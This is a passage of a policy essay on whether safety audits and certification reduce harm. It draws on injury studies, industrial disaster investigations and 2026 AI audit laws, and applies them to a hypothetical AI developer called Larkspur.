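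A *lost-time injury* is one that keeps a worker away beyond the day it happens. In Alberta, a broader category that also includes injured people who stay at work on modified duties fell by only 3%. Certified firms may therefore have had milder accidents, or they may have become better at finding light work for people with the same injuries. Alberta gives them a financial reason to find such work, offering up to 20% off their insurance premiums if they reduce the cost of claims. The American study of OHSAS 18001 gives less reason to suspect this, because cases in which an injured worker changed jobs or had restricted duties fell by 24%, and moving more people to light work would have increased them.

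Promoters of certification are more confident than the researchers. IHSA, the association that runs COR in Ontario, advertises certified workplaces as "proven to be 28% safer" in its *COR Safer Workplaces Billboard*. Macpherson and McLeod found no effect outside construction, and warn that selection bias may have influenced even the construction result.

If safer firms tend to seek certification, a customer can use the certificate to choose a safe supplier, even if certification has never prevented an injury. But this selection effect is no reason for a government to make certification compulsory, because once every firm has a certificate, it no longer shows which firms are safer.

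Reviews of the wider research have been cautious. In 2007 Lynda Robson and colleagues at Toronto's Institute for Work & Health found 23 relevant articles on safety management systems, both voluntary and compulsory. They judged 13 good enough to use and rated only one of those as high quality. Most results were favorable, but the reviewers thought the evidence too weak to recommend for or against such systems. The larger studies since then have strengthened the case for these systems, though quality is still a problem. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work*, a 2022 systematic review, gave a low quality rating to a Spanish comparison of 1,189 companies with and without injury-prevention plans. Sivaraj and colleagues still call the evidence mixed, and suspect that weak study designs explain some of the disagreement.

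### Whether a higher score means fewer injuries

A certificate shows only whether a firm passed. Auditors often score firms too, and a useful audit should give safer firms better scores.

McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues' *An audit-based occupational health and safety recognition program* (2018) examined 9,221 certified firms in Alberta and found that, among larger employers, injury rates rose as audit scores fell. Among firms that used the small employers' version of the audit, scores had no relationship with injuries. Nearly half of those audits gave a score of 100%, so the scores barely distinguished one firm from another.

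British Columbia's construction firms showed a similar pattern. The Institute for Work & Health's *Employers certified by COR programs have greater reduction in injury rates* (2019) reports a clear difference in injuries between firms that scored the minimum of 80% and those that scored 96% or more. Six of the audit's fourteen parts accounted for most of the difference, particularly those on how firms investigated incidents and how they assessed and controlled hazards. An auditor with limited time at Larkspur might therefore spend more of it on what the company did after its last near miss than on the wording of its policies.

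In *Developing leading indicators from OHS management audit data*, Robson, Ibrahim and colleagues (2017) compared 1,240 Ontario firms' scores on a 122-item audit of health and safety management with their later injury claims. The scores generally failed to predict claims, even though the items within each part of the audit agreed well with one another, which usually suggests that they measure the same thing. Ontario mostly chose firms for this audit because of their poor claims records, so the firms may have been too similar for the scores to distinguish between them. It's also possible that the audit consistently measured something with little connection to injuries. Robson and colleagues advise against using such scores as early warnings until data show that they work.

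### Peer evaluations at nuclear plants

The US nuclear industry relies on a more demanding kind of review. Power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other plants. The team watches people work, interviews them and rates the plant from one (best) to five. A poor rating embarrasses chief executives, who learn how their plants compare with their peers', and raises insurance premiums, because the industry's insurer takes the ratings into account when it sets them.

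American nuclear plants produced less than 60% of their potential output around 1980 and have produced about 90% since the early 2000s. Emergency shutdowns have also become much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit for these improvements, but every US nuclear operator belongs to it, so there are no unreviewed plants for comparison. Regulation and ownership also changed over the same period. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and consolidation raised plants' operating performance by about 10%.

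INPO keeps its ratings confidential, so outsiders have had little chance to test whether plants with good ratings later have fewer serious failures. The closest public evidence is the safety-culture survey at 63 plants, which indicated current performance better than later performance.

### When researchers assign the auditors

The surest way to deal with selection is to choose at random who gets inspected. Harvard's *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries With No Detectable Job Loss* (2012) describes a study of more than 400 single-plant firms in California that the state picked at random for safety inspections. Their injury rates fell by about 9% relative to similar firms that the state could have picked but didn't. By contrast, McLeod, Macpherson and colleagues studied ordinary inspections in Alberta and found that injury claims generally didn't improve. Inspected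 construction firms had a 12% increase in claims in the first year, relative to firms without an inspection. Alberta's inspections may have been less effective, or inspectors may have gone to firms where safety was already getting worse.

A two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat went further and changed how auditors get their work. Factories there had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. The factories chose and paid the auditors, much as companies choose their certifiers. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator on the experiment, which covered 473 factories, and published it in 2013.

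Roughly half the factories kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers:

- assigned auditors at random;
- paid them a fixed fee from a central fund;
- sent independent engineers to repeat some of the measurements;
- in the second year, paid auditors more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the researchers' own measurements put the figure at 59%. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, where an auditor might place an invented number. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit. The difference held for audit firms that worked under both systems, so the old reports were false because of the incentives, not because auditors couldn't measure pollution properly.

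The factories' average emissions also fell by a modest amount, about 0.2 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk from an accurate report because the regulator could close factories.

This is the strongest evidence that how auditors are hired and paid can change what they report and how companies behave. It doesn't show which changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced most of them together. Random assignment alone might have achieved little if auditors had known nobody would repeat their measurements. Increasing ordinary scrutiny also has limits. In a related trial in Gujarat, the regulator roughly doubled its inspections of some factories and uncovered more violations, but average pollution barely fell.

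An AI auditor's work is harder to recheck than a chimney reading. A second auditor who compares Larkspur's release approvals with the server log should get the same answer as the first, but the two could easily and honestly disagree about whether the safety committee had taken an objection seriously.

### From frequent injuries to rare disasters

Injuries, violations and pollution are all common enough to be counted. Safety managers have often hoped that reducing small accidents also prevents large ones. The idea goes back to Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance investigator who estimated in 1931 that for every major injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents that hurt nobody.

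The number of minor accidents can indicate the risk of fatal ones if both have the same causes. A missing handrail can cause a bruise or a death, so fitting one helps prevent both, but it does nothing to prevent a gas leak. Saloniemi and Oksanen found that fatal accidents in Finnish construction tended to be more common when fewer non-fatal accidents were recorded. Firms may have been reporting fewer minor injuries, or deaths may have had different causes. In either case, the number of recorded non-fatal accidents would have been a poor guide to the risk of death.

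Larkspur could have the same trouble. An audit might help it reduce wrong doses from its medical chatbot, which happen often enough to measure, but that reduction would be very little evidence about whether someone will use Heron to make a pathogen.

### Why a dozen developers are too few

The obvious response is to measure catastrophes directly, but there are too few companies. Suppose a government could choose six of the twelve developers at random for audits and leave the other six alone. If audits made no difference, each catastrophe would be equally likely to happen in either group. The chance that the first six would all happen in the same group is

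2 × 0.5^6 ≈ 3%,

which just meets the usual 5% standard for statistical evidence. Five wouldn't, because the chance would be about 6%. So even a perfect result would require at least six catastrophes. If each unaudited developer had a 2% chance of causing one every year, that group would need about 50 years to produce six.

Real results are rarely perfect, since some audited companies would probably have catastrophes too. The next table shows what it would take to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit of audits, assuming the same 2% risk without them:

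| What audits do to the yearly risk | Catastrophes needed | Years needed with twelve developers |
|---|---|---|
| Cut it by 90% | 9 | About 70 |
| Cut it by half | About 70 | About 380 |
| Cut it by 20% | About 630 | About 2,900 |

The last row uses the effect that the OHSAS 18001 study found for ordinary injuries. If the true risk were ten times lower, every figure in the right-hand column would be about ten times higher. The table also assumes that nothing else changes, but the first catastrophe would transform the industry and end the experiment. Alberta's researchers could detect a 14% difference because they studied more than 25,000 firms and a kind of accident that happens every day.

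Nuclear power has far more operating experience than AI but still has too little data. American reactors have run for more than 4,000 reactor-years since Three Mile Island without another meltdown. By the same 5% standard, that record rules out only a yearly meltdown risk above roughly one in 1,300 per reactor.

Researchers could still run experiments on the many small decisions inside each developer. An auditor at Larkspur could announce that she will recheck every change to a random half of the company's safety filters. If engineers make 2,000 changes to each half in a year, 60 changes (3%) might lack a second signature in the rechecked half, compared with 100 (5%) in the other. That gap is probably too large to be due to chance. Larkspur would then know that rechecking makes engineers follow the signature rule more often. To judge whether it also makes a disaster less likely, the company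 would need to know how often a second engineer catches a dangerous change.

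## What accident investigations found about earlier audits

Nobody can count catastrophes at AI companies, but investigators have studied disasters in other industries in great detail, often reading the audits from the years before. Skeptics of process audits expect those audits to have missed the cause, while defenders expect the auditors to have found it and the managers to have ignored them. Four disasters give some support to both views.

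| Disaster | What someone had checked | What they reported | What was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piper Alpha oil platform, North Sea, July 1988; 167 dead | Permits for maintenance work, which the lead safety operator monitored | No problems | Staff often ignored the permit procedure |
| Ali Enterprises clothing factory, Karachi, September 2012; more than 250 dead | Working conditions, about two months earlier | The factory met the standard | Workers could not get out |
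| Texas City refinery, Texas, March 2005; 15 dead | Process safety, in May 2004 | Overdue inspections and unfinished repairs | The company had not fixed problems it knew about |
| Brumadinho dam, Brazil, January 2019; about 270 dead | The dam's stability, in September 2018 | The dam was stable | The safety margin was thin and the data were unreliable |

### Paperwork accepted for practice

A permit to work is a form that should stop anyone from starting a machine while someone else is working on it. On the day of the explosion, Piper Alpha had two permits for the same pump, one to repair it and one to test its relief valve. The Center for Chemical Process Safety's *Piper Alpha Case History* (2005), a summary of Lord Cullen's public inquiry, describes what probably happened. The valve job was unfinished when the shift ended, so a supervisor suspended that permit and returned it to the control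 room without telling the operators. The two permits weren't cross-referenced and were probably in different places. When another pump failed that evening, the operators knew only about the repair permit. They started the first pump, which had a loosely fitted plate in place of the valve, and the resulting leak exploded.

Before the Piper Alpha disaster, staff often left signatures and gas test results off permits, and operators often signed off jobs without inspecting them. Managers believed the permit system worked because the lead safety operator had reported no problems. They never checked for themselves, although a senior technician had raised concerns at headquarters earlier that year. A worker had also died nine months before the disaster, partly because the day shift had not passed on information. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Lord Cullen Piper Alpha investigator*, the board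 of inquiry into that death didn't examine the quality of the handover.

Government inspectors visited the Piper Alpha platform regularly and found enough wrong to prosecute its operator, Occidental. But a minister told Parliament that Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the disaster, thought the system put too little emphasis on auditing how Occidental managed safety (Hansard, 1990). Cullen recommended that the operator write a safety case and that the regulator keep reviewing it.

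### The wrong thing examined

Three weeks before the fire, RINA, an Italian certification company, had certified the clothing factory in Karachi under SA8000, a voluntary standard for working conditions. Zaheer (2012) writes in *Italy-based firm under fire for Karachi factory disaster* that certification follows an audit of a company's policies, procedures and documentation. Liberation News, a socialist outlet, reported that two inspectors had audited the factory, and that locked doors and barred windows trapped the workers.

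RINA (2018) maintains that the factory met the standard when its auditors assessed it, two months before the fire, but no longer did when the fire started. That could be true of the doors, which someone can lock quickly, but barred windows are harder to explain this way. The Clean Clothes Campaign's *Families affected by Ali Enterprises factory fire* cites a computer simulation by the research group Forensic Architecture as showing that the factory was "manifestly unsafe". A Pakistani court ruled in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire. No auditor could have been expected to predict arson, but an auditor could have asked how several hundred people would get out of the building.

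The campaign also argues that the certificate removed any incentive for the owners or their main customer, the German retailer KiK, to make the factory safer, in which case the audit may have been worse than none. Survivors' and labor groups complained to the Italian body that handles complaints under OECD guidelines for companies. According to the Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*, after months of mediation RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to families and required better auditing.

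### Findings that nobody fixed

Auditors at Texas City had a better record of finding problems. The explosion there happened after workers restarting a unit overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The refinery's owner, BP, then set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to review safety at all five of its US refineries. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) read years of earlier audits, although its task did not include establishing the cause of the explosion.

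In 1998, auditors at Texas City reported that 44% of the actions from hazard assessments were behind schedule. In 2001, they found many overdue inspections of relief systems, alarms and pressure vessels. In 2004, they again found overdue inspections and a "significant number" of overdue safety recommendations. Dittrick (2007), in *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*, reports that BP's own audits, reports and investigations had identified many of the problems that led to the accident.

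Some audit findings were marked as closed even though the problem remained. At BP's Cherry Point refinery, auditors found in 2002 that staff had not tested the fire-water systems in two units. The refinery marked the finding as closed, but in 2005 the next auditors found that staff still hadn't done the tests. They wrote that the refinery had closed the finding "with intent of compliance—not actual compliance".

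The Baker panel thought this happened because nobody independent of the refinery checked whether it had fixed a problem until the next audit, up to three years later. Refinery managers had wide freedom in how they responded, and little of what the auditors found reached BP's executives.

The audits were also shallow. They typically took one working week. Almost all the auditors were BP employees, and BP didn't require them to have any training in auditing. The audits focused more on whether each refinery had the management systems the law required than on whether those systems made it safer. The panel's consultants sent five or six people to each of the other four refineries for two weeks. At two of them, the consultants found problems that they believed an earlier BP audit had missed.

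Occidental had also ignored good advice from auditors, who recommended in 1983 that it stop switching Piper Alpha's fire pumps to manual whenever divers were in the water. The pumps were on manual on the night of the disaster, and nobody could reach them. Following the advice might not have saved many lives, however, because tests two months before the disaster had found about half the sprinkler heads blocked in the part of the platform where the fires were worst.

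### Fewer injuries, but no safer from explosions

A falling injury rate is poor evidence that a tower won't overflow, but BP's executives had reason to think safety was improving because fewer of their workers were getting hurt.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) describes how Texas City's bonus plan reinforced the mistake. Half of the bonus depended on costs and a tenth on safety. For 2003–2004, the only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which excludes deaths. Three people died at Texas City in 2004. That year's report to the chief executive on BP's refining and marketing business described "real advancements" in safety and didn't mention the deaths.

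But a study that BP commissioned in 2002 had warned of a possible major accident, after more than 80 leaks of flammable material in two years. Yet the refinery's measures of process safety, such as overdue valve tests, did not affect anyone's bonus. The government regulator also concentrated on workplaces with high injury rates. According to Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report*, the regulator had completed one process safety inspection at Texas City in 30 years.

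### A conflicted auditor

The dam near Brumadinho held back waste from an iron mine owned by the Brazilian company Vale. Engineers describe a dam's stability with a *factor of safety*, the strength that holds it up divided by the forces that could bring it down. At a factor of one, the dam is on the point of collapse.

TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, calculated a safety factor of 1.09 for a sudden failure in which water had no time to drain out of the waste. If the waste was about 8% weaker than the engineers assumed, the factor would fall to one (1/1.09 ≈ 0.92), the point at which the dam would be expected to fail. Their data were not reliable enough to rule this out. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Corrego Feijao Safety Audit Summary* (2019) describes unreliable water pressure measurements and reports that none of the instruments for detecting movement inside the dam had been installed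 correctly.

TÜV SÜD declared the dam stable anyway. A committee that investigated for Vale found that TÜV SÜD had lowered the minimum safety factor it required to below the figure it had measured. TÜV SÜD justified this by citing a scientific article that was never meant to set minimums, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *O rompimento da barragem de Brumadinho*. The committee also identified a conflict of interest, because TÜV SÜD had accepted a considerably larger consulting contract from Vale around the time of the audit.

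TÜV SÜD's engineers knew about the danger. Fox News (2019) quotes an internal email from May 2018 about the stability study: "everything points that it won't pass". Vale had also dismissed two earlier firms that refused to certify the dam, so TÜV SÜD could see that it might be dismissed too if it refused. This case doesn't fit either side's prediction very well, since the auditor found the problem and signed the declaration anyway.

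TÜV SÜD defends the declaration, saying it described the dam's condition when the company sent it to Vale. Its chief executive suggested in Mining Weekly's *TÜV SÜD pulls out of dam safety checks after Brazil disaster* that heavy equipment or detonations might have disturbed the dam in the following four months. Brazil's Comptroller General opened proceedings against two TÜV SÜD companies over allegedly fraudulent information, according to Controladoria-Geral da União's *Relatório Final*.

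A more independent auditor might still have been too optimistic. World Mine Tailings Failures' *Brumadinho Engineering History*, which discusses a later expert panel's report, explains that engineers followed almost universal practice and that their standard analyses consistently overstated the dam's stability. Yet Hill (2019), in *Brazil dam*, reports that even these analyses fell short of the official safety level for certification. An auditor who applied the normal limit would therefore have had to refuse to certify the dam.

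### What 44 accident reports blamed

Two studies by the same researchers suggest that these problems are common. Hutchinson, Dekker and Rae (2024), in *How audits fail according to accident investigations*, examined 44 reports on major accidents and collected what investigators thought earlier audits could have done differently. They identified nine kinds of failure in four groups:

- Auditors misjudged how serious a threat was.
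- They did too little about known problems that were getting worse.
- People were confused about what an audit was for and what it covered.
- Auditors neglected critical hazards, concentrated on paperwork, or praised a company while missing the threat altogether.

Texas City fits the second group well, and the factory in Karachi fits the last. None of the four groups specifically covers conflicts of interest, which were the most obvious problem at Brumadinho.

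The other study, *Audit masquerade*, is about the corrective actions that companies take after safety audits. Its subtitle describes audits as providing "comfort rather than treatment for serious safety problems". Discussing the research on the podcast The Safety of Work, Hutchinson described audits as "very socio-political" because of the power and conflicting interests involved. An auditor who finds an untested fire pump can ask the company to test the pump or to improve the form for recording tests. The company can complete either corrective action, but only testing the pump shows whether it works.

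### Successful audits leave no inquiry

These cases can't show how often audits fail, because investigations only cover accidents that happened, not those that audits prevented. Suppose 100 plants each have a weakness that could destroy them. Auditors find it at 80, and the owners fix it. Five of the other 20 plants explode, and investigators conclude in all five cases that the audits failed. If the audits had been useless and a quarter of all 100 plants had exploded, investigators would have reached the same conclusion in all 25 cases. Investigators would find that audits failed every time in both scenarios, even though the audits in the first prevented 20 explosions.

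The Baker panel partly avoided this problem by also studying four refineries that had not exploded. It found overdue work and recurring audit findings at all four. In 2002, for example, BP's Carson refinery in California had 650 relief valves overdue for inspection. Poor follow-up was therefore a sign of problems at BP, but it would have been a weak predictor of which refinery would explode.

Investigators also judge earlier audits knowing that an accident followed. Sidney Dekker, a co-author of both audit studies, warned in *Reconstructing human contribution to accidents* (Dekker, 2002) that hindsight makes it hard to understand why people's decisions seemed sensible at the time. An overdue valve test looks like an obvious warning after a refinery explodes, but before that it was one item in a long list. Adaptive Capacity Labs similarly objects to claims about what would have happened if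 somebody had acted differently, because they distract investigators from why people acted as they did. Hutchinson and colleagues studied such claims, so their results are good evidence of what investigators expect from audits, but weaker evidence that better audits would have prevented the accidents.

### Checks for AI developers

None of these investigations concerned an AI company, so the following checks are inferences from them.

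An auditor at Larkspur could start by retesting the findings of previous audits, including those the company has closed. She could also give the directors a list of every overdue safety action and its age.

An auditor can look for approvals that are safe separately but dangerous together, like Piper Alpha's two permits. One team at Larkspur might have permission to switch off the filter for a test, while another has permission to give a new customer access to the same servers. The auditor can list every exception in force on a particular day and ask whether anyone who approves a launch sees them all.

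Brumadinho is a reason to record, before testing starts, which results would block a release. If someone relaxes that limit after seeing the results, the auditor should report both versions and who made the change. The same rule should apply to her own criteria. Larkspur should also disclose what else it buys from her firm, and let her speak to any previous auditor who resigned, refused to sign or lost the contract.

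She should check which measures of safety affect managers' bonuses. If the bonuses depend only on common errors, such as wrong doses from the medical chatbot, managers have little financial reason to work on the pathogen risk.

RINA and TÜV SÜD could both answer their critics that conditions may have changed after the audit. AI models change faster than factories or dams, so an auditor should list in her report the versions and safeguards she examined and the changes that would make her conclusion out of date.

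If she has time for only one of these checks, reading the old findings is probably the best choice. It takes a day or two, and a company that hasn't fixed known problems is unlikely to do much about new ones.

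## Whether the law should require outside review, and by whom

A company can leave audit findings unfixed for years if nobody has the power to make it act. Unless a law requires an audit, it can also decline to have one. As of December 2026, Illinois is the only American state with a law requiring frontier developers to hire an auditor, and that requirement doesn't take effect until 2028.

### What Illinois will require

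The Illinois Senate passed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act 52 to 5, and the House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. The governor signed it in early July 2026. The act's audit requirement applies to a *large frontier developer*, a company that has trained or begun training a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

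Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* correctly gives 1 January 2027 as the date the act takes effect, but only some duties begin then, such as filing a statement of the company's main owners with the state's emergency management agency. The duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor begin on 1 January 2028. The act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first report could appear as late as 2029.

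Summaries also differ on what the auditor checks. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed requires an audit of compliance with Section 10, the part on safety frameworks, as DLA Piper (2026) recognizes. Other summaries are broader. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes an audit of compliance with the act's obligations in general, and Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* describes auditors "examining model risks and mitigations".

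Section 10 requires a developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment and internal use of its models. The developer therefore writes most of the audit criteria. It can revise them at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within thirty days. For example, Larkspur could raise its biology threshold in November and still pass an audit in January.

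But Section 10 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. On a plain reading, the auditor has to check this too. She could compare a developer's public risk report with its private version, as METR did at Anthropic, and a misleading public version would breach the law. This check may be the most useful part of the audit.

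In her report, she must state whether the company has "substantially complied", explain any material deviations and recommend improvements. She must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have enough authority. At Larkspur, she would have to consider whether anyone in charge of safety could in practice have delayed Heron.

The rules on who may do this work are loose. The company chooses the auditor, who needs "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in the safety of frontier models, but doesn't need a license. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The act doesn't define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether this rule would exclude an auditor with a large consulting contract, like the one TÜV SÜD had with Vale.

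The auditor is entitled to all "materials" she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the company publishes, though the company can make her read them on its premises and restrict the notes she takes. The access clause doesn't mention employees. An auditor could argue that accepted auditing standards, which she must follow under the act, require interviews, but a reluctant company could dispute this.

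Within thirty days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If those officials ask to see the report, the act entitles them only to a redacted version.

Only the attorney general can seek penalties, which go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Failing to hire an auditor and failing to follow the framework are both violations, so an unfavorable report could become evidence in court. But the fines are small. If adding a safeguard would cost Larkspur $40 million, a $1 million fine wouldn't persuade it to add one even if it were certain to be caught, though the publicity might.

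### California, New York and a bill that failed

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that neither California nor New York has an equivalent of Illinois's audit requirement. As Cooley (2026) explains, those states have developers assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them, while Illinois adds independent verification.

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to report how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used none could apparently comply by saying so. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, follows California's approach and adds an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. The largest developers operate in all three states, so the Illinois audit will probably work as a national one.

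In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger California bill that would have required yearly outside audits from 2026. Its requirement for a detailed assessment of internal controls closely resembles the one Illinois later adopted. But SB 1047 would also have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Its auditors would have checked compliance with that prohibition, while Illinois auditors check a framework that may not include one.

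Other state bills have dealt with who should be allowed to audit. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models, and given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. Virginia's HB 797 took up a similar idea of independent verification organizations. California's more modest AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enroll with a state agency, which would also have collected complaints about them from the public. A register helps customers identify auditors, but doesn't show whether they are competent.

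### What Europe requires

The EU AI Act gives a regulator strong powers but does not require an outside audit of governance. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

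The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice fills in the details for companies that sign it. Signatories assign responsibility for overseeing, managing and checking systemic risks. They also bring in qualified outsiders to test a model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone suitable after a proper search. At least once a year, they review their own framework to check whether they followed it and whether it is adequate. Illinois doesn't require auditors to judge whether a company's framework is adequate, and under the EU Code the company makes that judgment itself.

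The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can challenge the answer. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require a company to restrict or withdraw a model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million, which might well persuade Larkspur to add its $40 million safeguard.

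### Audits of the largest online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act is the nearest working precedent for compulsory governance audits. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have sold the company related consulting in the previous twelve months, and its fee can't depend on the result. It also can't audit the same company for more than ten years in a row. The auditor judges compliance with each legal duty as positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the auditor recommends changes, the company has a month to explain in writing how it will make them, or why it won't.

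The first reports under the EU's audit rules for online platforms came out in late 2024, mostly from large accounting firms. Auditors reached negative conclusions about particular duties at several platforms, so paid auditors can criticize powerful clients in public. They could check specific duties, such as keeping a public record of advertisements, fairly directly. The duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections, was much harder to check because there was no agreed measure of success. The rules have each platform give its auditors the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance, which creates the same difficulty as letting an AI developer write its own framework.

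The case of X, Elon Musk's social network, suggests that the regulator matters more than the audits. The European Commission opened an investigation in December 2023. The following July, months before the first audits became public, it told X that it appeared to be breaking rules on verified accounts, advertising records and researchers' access to data. It fined X €120 million in December 2025. The audits may still have led to less visible improvements elsewhere, but this is hard to know because every platform of that size must be audited, which leaves no unaudited ones to compare them with.

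### The White House accord

In the United States, the federal government has so far relied on promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of its text, which sets out four layers of "controls and audits". In early December the companies agreed on dates, which Stan (2026), in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*, lists:

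| Layer | What each company promised | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls on models in training and in use | A roadmap for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| | Minimum internal standards for them | 31 January 2027 |
| An internal team that checks the controls | To form the team | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent external auditor or evaluator | To hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| An independent committee of the board | To aim to hold a meeting that reviews compliance | 31 January 2027 |

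The accord's design is sensible and closely follows the Three Lines Model, with an outsider and a board committee added. But *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements and that Trump called it morally binding. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies has no statutory authority.

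Who may do the assessing is also undefined, as Schellman's chief executive has complained. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that there is no date for finishing an audit, no clear penalty for missing a deadline, and no definition of the "critical areas" the controls should cover.

Two phrases in the text could matter more than these gaps. A company may hire an "auditor or evaluator", so an organization that tests models might satisfy the third layer without looking at who approves a release. The outsider assesses whether controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended, so a weak control would pass if it worked as designed.

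In the accord, the six signatories accept that it may eventually make sense to turn these steps into law. Until then, signing is voluntary, and Microsoft and Amazon have not signed. The best argument for a legal requirement is probably that a developer has less reason to volunteer if it has more to hide.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill whose text is dated 22 July. According to *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), OpenAI backed the bill in September. Congress had not passed it by early December.

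The bill has two levels of review, which depend on a company's revenue and its spending on AI development over the previous three years. The largest companies would undergo both.

| | Large developer | Very large developer |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue over three years | Above $50 million | Above $5 billion |
| AI spending over three years | At least $1 billion | At least $10 billion |
| Reviewer | An independent auditor, without a license | A verification organization licensed by the Commerce Department |
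| What the reviewer judges | Whether the company follows its framework | Whether the framework, governance and safeguards are adequate |
| How often | Yearly | Continuing, with a report at least every six months |
| What the government can see | The full report for the Commerce Department, a redacted one for the Attorney General | The full report and supporting material for both |

The yearly audit resembles the Illinois one, with some improvements. The auditor would have a right of access to staff and systems as well as documents, and a company that redacted the published report would have to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy. The department would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company couldn't write one without substance.

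The licensed review goes much further, because the verifier would judge whether the company had reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level, which the bill defines as one at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is the right kind of question, but the answer could depend almost entirely on whose estimate the verifier believes. Larkspur's two specialists put the yearly chance of a pathogen attack that kills a million people at 0.01% and 1%, which works out to 100 and 10,000 expected deaths a year. If Larkspur predicts that Heron will help doctors save 2,000 lives a year, the model would pass on the lower estimate and fail on the higher one. The company also has a strong incentive to estimate the benefits generously.

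The verifier would send each report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften it first. The company would then have fourteen days to describe what it was doing about any recommendations, and the verifier would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. Under the bill, later regulations would determine when a company must make the changes.

A verifier could lose its license if models it had approved turned out not to meet the standard. It could defend itself by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the company failed to carry out. This gives verifiers a strong reason to put bad news in writing. It may also encourage them to recommend everything they can think of, which would make it harder for companies to tell which recommendations matter. Losing the license would be a careless verifier's main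 risk, because the bill protects licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct.

If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. The three state laws and the accord give no American official a comparable power over release.

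### Who should do the reviewing

A private auditor whom the company chooses is the easiest to arrange and can hire whatever experts the job needs. But the auditor depends on a client who can hire someone else instead, and the trial in Gujarat showed how badly that can distort results. None of the American laws or bills described here stops the developer from choosing its own auditor.

Licensing would deter some bad auditors, but verifiers would still depend on very few clients. Suppose six developers count as very large and three verifiers hold licenses, with two clients each. A verifier that loses one client for being too strict loses half its income. The regulator would also hesitate to revoke a license, because two developers would lose their reviewer and the other verifiers may not have the staff to take them on. The bill would at least have Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability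 Office, report every year on whether the market is working. Assigning verifiers and paying them from a common fund, as in Gujarat, would do more to reduce their dependence on clients.

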